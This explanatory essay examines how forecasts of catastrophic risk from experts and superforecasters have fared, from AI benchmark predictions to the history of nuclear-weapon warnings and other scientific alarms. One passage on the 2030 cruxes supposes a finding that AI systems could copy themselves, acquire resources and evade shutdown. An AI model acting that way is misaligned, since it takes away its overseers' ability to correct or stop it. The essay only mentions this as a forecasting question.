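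The organisers could not reward participants for correctly predicting human extinction, so they rewarded persuasive explanations, accuracy on nearer events, and accurate guesses of what other participants would predict. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For a catastrophe from any cause, the experts' 20% was only about twice the superforecasters' 9%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten points out that they mostly agreed where there was clear past data, such as how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about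 things that had never happened, where an assessor most needs to know whom to believe.

Four months of discussion hardly changed this. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views because events were less likely to embarrass them on distant questions. In support, it reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

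Participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is only weak evidence that the risks are low, because people with typical views can guess what others think by assuming that others agree with them, whether or not those views are right.

The format may have been partly to blame. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, as saying the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He said many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for comments on a forecast and having forgotten the details by then. A commenter on the institute's announcement put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

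The institute later gave 22 people a better chance to persuade one another, in a study that its research director, Ezra Karger, describes in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried participants initially put the risk at about 25% and the sceptics at about 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. Poor discussion therefore can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

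The 22 also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides' estimates closer together. On average, the answer to their best question would have narrowed the 25-percentage-point gap by only about one point. One possible event was a finding by independent testers that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. By conservation of expected evidence, not seeing this finding by 2030 should lower their estimate from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

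The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next 1,000 years. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the harm would come.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the organisers could score the first 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily have been due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the middle of a group to its 3rd percentile.

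However, the typical participant forecast less accurately than a rule that extended the current trend, and even less accurately than one that predicted no change. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the largest difference between groups, but the median still wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend. On questions like these, an assessor gains more from combining many people's forecasts than from choosing the right group.

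Both groups underestimated AI. Four of the questions were about scores on standard tests of AI systems and the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
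| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Each figure in the last column can be read as a likelihood ratio for how far to trust each group on the speed of AI. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour. But the rapid improvement of language models drove all four, so multiplying the ratios partly counts the same surprise four times. If the results amount to a single result, the ratio is only about 3. The right figure is between 3 and 65, probably nearer to 3.

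Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and here the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

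The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters had in both fields. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was very fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where progress stalled. The results may therefore reflect each group's general expectations about the pace of technological progress more than its understanding of either technology.

An earlier contest is another reason not to make too much of the experts' lead on AI. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict scores on two of the same tests, MATH and MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters underestimated progress in that contest and in a follow-up for 2023, and that AI experts had underestimated it even more.

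### AI forecasts that events overtook

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

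Todd, a writer on AI, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

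The largest misses were in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026, 28 years before that date. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve one by 2040. That forecast was right about the outcome but much too cautious about the date.

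Todd's comparison covers a period in which AI progress sped up, so anyone who always expects rapid progress would look accurate. It is also one person's selection of forecasts, and many of the misses have the same cause. Company leaders profit when people expect rapid progress, which is a reason to discount their timelines. Even with the comparison's limits, their record since early 2025 suggests that this discount should be small, at least for predictions about the next year or two. That record does not justify an equally small discount for their predictions about safety.

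The institute's panel also makes it possible to see who changes their mind as results come in. It surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, it repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Participants answered on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, 8 is one of the century, like electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, like agriculture. The results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

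| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact, summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average expected impact, spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the two groups halved in nine months. The public's forecasts hardly changed. On software tasks, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who may not have been the same people, barely changed their forecasts after months of argument. Their response to events this time is a good sign about their judgment, although their forecasts also needed more correction than the experts' did.

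The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, which covered catastrophes. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, which ran in June and July 2026 and covered benefits such as longer lives and faster economic growth. Neither wave changes the finding about who revised their timelines most.

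AI's progress at forecasting has also been a surprise. In an earlier survey wave, discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), superforecasters predicted that AI would beat them on a standard forecasting test in 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on that test by July 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a contest that summer between ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems was close to a tie.

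An assessor can now get a skilled forecast cheaply from an AI system, but these systems' records come from the same kinds of question as people's records. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how much less successful the systems are on less traditional questions, such as what would happen if another event occurred first. Many questions about a technology's risks take that form.

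### Predicting capability and predicting harm

Nearly all of these scores are for forecasts of what AI can do and how soon. Of the six parts of a risk question, they mainly test those about whether anyone can build the technology and when. They provide little evidence of how well people can predict how it could fail, how institutions would respond or how many people would die.

People who predict AI's abilities well can still be poor at predicting its effects. The research group Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median forecast for the score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But respondents expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, and the total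 was $30.4 billion. They also expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, which was roughly three times the actual share.

One of their questions that came closer to harm was whether OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. That is a reason for these forecasters to worry more about what the models make possible, but it doesn't settle whether anyone will use a model in this way or whether the police would stop them.

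Disagreement about timing explains only part of the gap between the tournament's superforecasters and experts. Astral Codex Ten reports that the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1% when the organisers told them to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070. A superforecaster who accepted that they had expected AI to progress too slowly would therefore still be at a third of the experts' 3%, and the experts' estimate might also rise on the same assumption. The rest of the gap is about what such AI would do, which mathematics tests cannot settle.

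This also helps explain why accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk. A person can correctly predict that AI will improve quickly and still think that people will control it, or misjudge the speed but be right about the danger.

Forecasts of catastrophes are even harder to score because catastrophes are rare. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and checking it takes repeated trials. Suppose one engineer gives each reactor of a certain type a 1% chance of a serious release in its lifetime, and another gives it 3%. If no reactor ever has a release, it takes 113 independent reactor lifetimes for the evidence to favour the first engineer's estimate by 10 to 1. Human extinction allows only one trial, and nobody would be left to record it if it happened.

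Older predictions, some of them now decades old, are often hard to check. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has examined the accuracy of long-range forecasts, found that many were too vague to judge. Others depend on information that is hard to find or that no one collects any more.

### When a short record should change the weights

A short record should change each group's weight on a part of the question if the scored predictions concern that part and the groups disagreed about them beforehand. The four AI results meet both conditions for the speed of AI progress. An assessor who initially trusted the groups equally and treats the four results as one with a ratio of 3 should now give experts three-quarters of the weight on that part and superforecasters a quarter.

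For example, superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that human-level AI will exist by 2030, as judged by Nick Bostrom, and experts gave 9%. Equal weights produce an estimate of 5%, and the new weights produce 7%. Both groups made these forecasts in 2022 and have since proved to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Changing the weights can't correct an error that both groups made, so an assessor should also raise the result or ask both groups again.

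The superforecasters' faster updating is a reason not to give experts much more than three-quarters of the weight. If superforecasters now respond to new results more readily than experts do, their current forecasts may be better than their old ones, and they already expect faster progress on software tasks. The public's record on this part is poor enough to justify giving its forecasts very little weight, but that record has no bearing on questions of value, such as which losses matter most.

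The forecasting record does not test the other parts of the question, so the weights on those parts should stay the same. Experts succeeded at forecasting AI benchmarks where superforecasters failed, but this is not a reason to prefer the experts' guesses about how governments would respond to an accident, or to ignore the superforecasters' low estimates of harm altogether.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and will provide more evidence. If Bostrom has said by then that human-level AI exists, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought he was unlikely to say so.

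## Nuclear weapons as a test case

Most tournament questions about catastrophe will stay open for decades, but events in 1945 settled the argument about atomic bombs, so an assessor can compare what people said beforehand with what happened. The popular story is that physicists saw the danger first and everyone else was slow to listen. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI scientists today are divided, whereas roughly 100 out of 100 of the scientists who built the bomb would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of catastrophe.

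This may well be true of scientists who already knew that they could build a bomb. But for forty years before that, specialists disagreed about whether anyone could, and the most eminent mostly said that no one could.

### Warnings and denials, 1903 to 1933

The first well-known warning came from a chemist, Frederick Soddy, who had studied radioactivity with the physicist Ernest Rutherford in Montreal. In 1903 Soddy described the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) credits him with first drawing public attention to the danger. Soddy later lectured about atomic energy in London, Cambridge and Manchester. During the First World War he estimated that a pound of matter held as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite.

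Soddy's work inspired H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956. The novel's bombs are small and, unlike real ones, burn indefinitely. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) counts the book as only a moderately good example, partly because Wells may not have meant it as a warning.

Rutherford thought there was little to fear. In April 1914 he told the US National Academy of Sciences that the control over radioactivity imagined in Wells's novel did not look promising. He later reassured a friend that an atomic explosion, if feasible, would have happened long ago on a planet so old, and added, "I sleep quite soundly at nights." The American physicist Robert Millikan accused Soddy of raising a "hobgoblin" and believed that the creator had made the universe foolproof. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told the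 British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy with existing methods and knowledge was "talking moonshine".

Rutherford had good evidence for this. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts of energy, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

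The calculation ruled out one method, but it couldn't rule out methods that nobody had thought of yet. Rutherford allowed for this by referring to existing methods, although he also believed that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. He was less sure in private, and around 1930 he had told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that the experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Newspaper readers would not have known about that conversation. The *New York Herald Tribune* reported the 1933 speech under a headline calling an atom-powered world absurd.

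A writer in UnHerd argues that an educated layperson in 1933, hearing Soddy and Rutherford contradict each other, should have been very uncertain and a little scared. That is reasonable advice about the long run, but the two men were partly answering different questions. Soddy was talking about how much energy atoms contain, and Rutherford about whether anyone could get it out. Rutherford was the better guide to what existing equipment could do, though neither man could say what someone else might invent.

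### Szilard's chain reaction

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had left Germany soon after Hitler took power, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls thinking of a way round the problem while waiting at a traffic light. If an element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms, releasing four neutrons, and so on. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would have split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Nobody would need to supply a projectile for each atom, so Rutherford's arithmetic would no longer apply.

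Szilard, a physicist who had not yet worked in nuclear physics, credited Wells's novel with showing him what a chain reaction could lead to. The idea of an atomic bomb had therefore passed from Soddy, a chemist, to Wells, a novelist, and then to Szilard. Physicists were not the first to raise the alarm, although Soddy was certainly a domain expert.

Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, because other scientists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. When he took the idea to Rutherford's laboratory, he proposed using protons and alpha particles, which Rutherford knew would be hopelessly inefficient. Szilard later told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of the office.

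In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction and asked the British War Office to keep it secret. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936, after he explained that the process could contribute to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. He then spent years looking for a suitable element. After ruling out indium too, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent.

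In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian tells Grace that nobody in 1934 had a good reason to think Szilard's idea was workable. Szilard's patent depended on a nuclear process that no one had observed, and it mixed one good idea with several bad ones. Wellerstein calls him half crank and half visionary. The physicists who ignored Szilard judged his idea fairly on the evidence they had, even though it turned out to be right.

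Because Szilard kept his work secret, the public heard mostly from the doubters. In December 1934 an American newspaper reported that Einstein had called the effort to release atomic energy fruitless. In January 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, a leading nuclear theorist, said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. A few specialists disagreed in public, including the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who predicted at the 1935 Nobel ceremonies that scientists would learn to produce explosive nuclear reactions. But a reader counting the opinions of famous physicists would have missed the most specific warning, which Szilard was hiding from Germany.

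### What physicists thought in 1939

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element about half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split, a process Frisch named fission. When Bohr heard about it, he said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Szilard cabled the Admiralty asking it to ignore his letter about the patent.

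Specialists responded quickly to the new evidence. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that in the six years before fission became public, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Once fission was public, Enrico Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week. Oppenheimer at first "proved" fission impossible, but he changed his mind within hours of seeing the measurements and was soon talking about bombs. The earlier denials seem to have come mainly from a missing fact rather than a refusal to consider the danger.

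Szilard and Fermi still disagreed about what to do. Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results from Germany, and asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, to speak to Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When they asked him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, which he put at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

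Szilard recalled that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi thought this meant playing it down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have agreed on the 10% estimate and still argued about what to do, but a cheap experiment could improve the estimate. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn found in one afternoon that fission releases neutrons.

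Some reassurances were weaker than they sounded. Frisch thought at first that a chain reaction must be impossible, because otherwise uranium deposits could not exist. Rutherford had made the same kind of argument about the whole planet. The blog post *Don’t Worry* points out that this reasoning overlooks engineers' ability to create conditions that don't occur in nature, such as by slowing the neutrons down or separating out the rare kind of uranium that splits most easily.

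Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. On 16 April 1939 Bohr argued that nobody could separate enough of it, because making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". He was right that it would need industry on a national scale, though Ord estimates that the American project employed about one in a thousand Americans at its peak. Bohr's larger mistake was to assume that no government would make the effort. His knowledge of the nucleus didn't help him predict how institutions would respond.

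Szilard's campaign for secrecy had mixed results. He persuaded Fermi and several others to delay publishing, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its own measurements in March and April 1939. The April paper prompted scientists in Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union to look into bombs, and German officials held a secret meeting on 29 April. American physicists did not censor themselves effectively until mid-1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work on a bomb.

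### From Einstein's letter to Szilard's petition

Einstein had not heard of a nuclear chain reaction until July 1939, when Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner drove to his holiday cabin. They wanted him to warn the Belgians against selling uranium from the Congo to Germany. The plan grew into a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinted that Germany was interested. It also urged the government to secure uranium and to help speed up research, partly by finding money for it.

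A suspicious official could have read the letter as a request for funding, since Szilard had no post at Columbia and wanted to build a reactor. But he says that he and his colleagues meant to ask the government only for its endorsement, so that they could raise money from foundations. When the president's new Uranium Committee met in October, an army colonel said that troops' morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case perhaps someone should cut the army's budget, and the colonel promised them $2,000.

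Popular accounts, including those in UnHerd and Physics World, credit the letter with starting the Manhattan Project. In a 2015 case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, Grace found that the letter led to the Uranium Committee, but that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme (summarised in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). Szilard complained that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

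Wellerstein told Grace that the decisive push came from Britain. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated in a memorandum that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235 instead of tons. Their estimate was too low (the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but it made a bomb look practical. A British committee followed up their work and reported in 1941 that the United States could build one. The chairman of the American committee filed the report without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

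Frisch had thought that the existence of uranium deposits ruled out a chain reaction, and Peierls had published a paper on critical mass in June 1939 because he thought uranium-235 was unlikely to be separated. These doubts made their memorandum stronger evidence than another warning from Szilard, who had expected a chain reaction for six years and would probably have warned about one anyway.

By 1945 physicists were ahead of most politicians in worrying about the consequences of nuclear weapons. Szilard feared that using the bomb on Japan would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. He raised this with James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state. Byrnes replied that General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard doubted that anyone could know this about such a large country, especially since low-grade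 ore could also be used. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

In June 1945 a committee of project scientists under James Franck advised the government to demonstrate the bomb's power without mass slaughter before using it on Japan. In July Szilard circulated a petition in the Chicago laboratory opposing the bombing of Japanese cities on moral grounds. By his count, about 53 people signed the first version, including all the project's leading physicists there but hardly any chemists. According to the Nuclear Museum, a later, milder version said the attacks could not be justified at least until the United States had published its terms and given Japan a chance to surrender.

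Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, told the president in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives. But what he knew about gunpowder and TNT would have been the same whether or not uranium could sustain a chain reaction, so his opinion had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it was almost no evidence either way. Fermi's team had already sustained a chain reaction in a reactor in December 1942.

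### Two calculations about the bombs

The physicists who built the bomb also had to judge whether testing it would be safe. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, made estimates suggesting that the bomb would not produce enough heat or pressure. But Physics Today notes that nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates, so the physicists could not rule out runaway fusion by experiment. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

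In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report known as LA-602. They reasoned as follows:

1. Very hot nitrogen nuclei in the air can collide and fuse, which releases energy.
2. The heated air also loses energy as radiation.
3. The reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the air loses it.
4. Even if nitrogen reacted about as readily as was physically possible, the losses would always be larger than the gains.

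At extreme temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Reaching those temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and another effect would increase the losses in such a large fireball. The report still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was poor. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, confirmed with better calculations that no bomb could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans.

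Even a careful calculation can contain a mistake. If, to use made-up figures, one such calculation in 1,000 were badly wrong, and a wrong one left a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the remaining risk would be:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

However confident the calculation's result, the assessor could not put the risk below that without better reasons to trust the calculation.

Physicists made this sort of mistake in Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954. According to a mailing-list post by Clark (2001), which draws on a book by Bernard O'Keefe, who attended many of the American tests, the designers expected about 5 megatons at best and got more than 15. Much of the fuel was lithium-7, which they had assumed would hardly react, but the blast's neutrons broke it up and produced more fuel for fusion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese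 fishing boat.

Los Alamos physicists made both calculations, and they had far more data in 1954 than in 1946, so neither eminence nor experience explains why one was right and the other wrong. LA-602 asked whether the reaction could cross a limit, and assumed a value for the main unknown that was close to the most dangerous one. The Bravo team wanted a best estimate of the yield, and assumed that a reaction they knew little about would contribute nothing. When specialists have calculated that something is safe, an assessor should therefore ask what they assumed about anything they had not measured.

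### Four rules for August 1939

A reader in 1939 did not know how the story would end. Suppose that an official had to advise Roosevelt on the day Einstein signed the letter. Physicists had published evidence that uranium splits and releases more than one neutron per fission. Nobody had separated more than a trace of uranium-235, and nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had got. The official might have followed any of four simple rules:

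| Rule | Whose opinion counts | Advice in August 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most eminent | Bohr and Fermi, or else Einstein | Do nothing urgent, or else act at once |
| Wait for consensus | Nobody's yet | Wait |
| Ignore those with a stake | Almost nobody who understood fission | None |
| Treat a credible minority warning as a reason to investigate | Szilard, Wigner and Teller | Pay for experiments on uranium and graphite |

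An official who followed the most eminent scientists would have been calm about the risk in 1914, 1933 and 1936. By August 1939, those scientists disagreed. Einstein was the most famous physicist alive, but he had learned about chain reactions only a few weeks earlier, mostly from Szilard. Bohr and Fermi knew far more about nuclei. An official who acted mainly because of Einstein's name would have made the right decision, even though his fame was poor evidence for it.

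An official who waited for consensus would have waited a long time. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in April 1939, physicists agreed that a chain reaction would not blow up the world but disagreed about whether a bomb was practical. British specialists agreed in 1941 that it was, but according to Wellerstein, the American view that year was still that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. From 1940, most of the argument was secret, so an outsider would have seen no consensus until the United States bombed Hiroshima.

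In effect, the American government nearly followed this rule. Ord reports that it spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. The delay did little harm only because Germany's programme was far behind, which nobody in Washington could have known.

An official who ignored everyone with a stake would have had to ignore Szilard, who had filed patents and wanted research money, and probably also Wigner and Teller, who as Jewish refugees had personal reasons to fear Hitler. Fermi was competing for the same money, so the official would have had to ignore his doubts as well. That would have left people like the colonel, who had no stake in uranium and knew nothing about it. Ignoring only Szilard would have applied the rule to just one side. It would have been better to check whether Szilard's motive explained his warning. He had given his secret patent to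 the Admiralty without payment, which suggests he was not inventing a danger to make money.

The fourth rule would have been the best one to follow, because it didn't require the official to believe Szilard. Some people who doubted the bomb did follow it. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, thought a nuclear explosive unlikely in March 1939, but arranged for Fermi to brief the US Navy because the possibility needed exploring. In London, the physicist George Thomson considered a bomb far less likely than a power source, but within days of Joliot-Curie's April paper he had helped persuade the British government to try to buy up Belgian uranium. The experiments Szilard wanted would have cost about $6,000, a trivial sum compared with the $2 billion the bomb eventually cost or the harm a German one could have done.

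However, investigating a danger can bring it closer. Physicists needed the same measurements to judge whether to worry about a bomb as they did to build one, and Joliot-Curie's publication of them helped start several weapons programmes. Physics World reports that Szilard was later glad he had not begun his search for a chain reaction in Britain in the 1930s, because Germany might have used the results to get the bomb first. The rule therefore needs a condition about who sees the results.

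It also matters which warning the official was investigating. Szilard was right that a bomb was possible, but his fear that Germany would build one first proved mistaken. The project continued after Germany's defeat removed its original purpose. Szilard recalled that by the spring of 1945 it was "not clear what we were working for".

This section tests all four rules on a warning that people remember because it came true. If uranium had released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, Szilard would probably be known, if at all, as an eccentric who patented a reaction in beryllium, and Fermi's "Nuts!" would seem sensible. Other warnings from the same history were badly wrong. Soddy warned of a detonator that could blow up the whole earth, but no such detonator exists. In May 1939 the science reporter William Laurence told readers of the *New York Times* that a tiny amount of uranium-235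 would blow a hole 100 miles across.

Testing rules on a warning that proved true favours those that recommend listening over those that recommend waiting. How much this matters depends on the cost of the response. Checking 100 warnings at $6,000 each would have cost $600,000, which would be worth spending if even one of them was as serious as Szilard's. Responding to each with a Manhattan Project would have cost $200 billion, about twice the annual output of the American economy in 1939. An official considering a response on that scale would need to know how often such warnings prove right, which can't be estimated from a single famous success.

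## Other warnings, confirmed and mistaken

People arguing about a new danger tend to mention one old warning that suits them. Those who are worried bring up Szilard, and those who aren't bring up the Victorians who thought trains would drive passengers mad. It is fairer to take several warnings and sort them by who first alarmed the public and what happened afterwards:

| First to alarm the public | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Unsettled |
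|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | CFCs and the ozone layer (1974) | Recombinant DNA (1974) | Mirror life (2024) |
| Outsiders | Pesticides and wildlife (1962) | Railway madness (19th century); collider black holes (2008) | None of these |

Six cases can't show which group is more reliable, but their details help to explain why some warnings failed.

### Ozone and recombinant DNA

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks off chlorine atoms. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because each reaction leaves it free to start another. Manufacturers replied that the theory was unproven. James Lovelock,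 who had first measured CFCs over the Atlantic, had written in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard.

The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Official estimates of the eventual ozone loss then fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, so a careful reader would have worried less. In May 1985 three British researchers reported that the ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by about a third. Chlorine was the cause, but the models had left out the reactions that took place on the surface of icy clouds. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemical, but they hadn't predicted where the worst damage would occur or how fast it would happen.

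A month after their paper, eleven molecular biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* about the dangers of their own research. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, called recombinant DNA, and put it into bacteria. Berg had planned to insert genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, until colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped. The letter asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now argued against the rules.

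Within a few years most of the field thought it had overstated the danger. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss, who had wanted an even wider pause, spent years trying to breed a harmless strain of *E. coli*. In 1977 he wrote that the ordinary laboratory strain was already too weak to start an epidemic. US officials relaxed most of the rules over the next few years, thousands of laboratories did the experiments, and nobody has traced an epidemic to them. The biologists were clearly sincere, since they had interrupted their careers to give this warning. But they had little data on whether the bacteria could survive outside a laboratory.

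### Railways, pesticides and colliders

Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting and speed of trains could injure the brain. They thought many passengers might have a hidden madness that would break out mid-journey. Newspapers spread the idea, and some railway by-laws assigned "insane persons" to a separate carriage. Millions of people then travelled by train without going mad. The doctors should have been the right people to judge an illness, even though they were outsiders to railway engineering. But they seem to have relied on stories of violent passengers, and a busy railway would have carried a few such passengers even if the motion was harmless.

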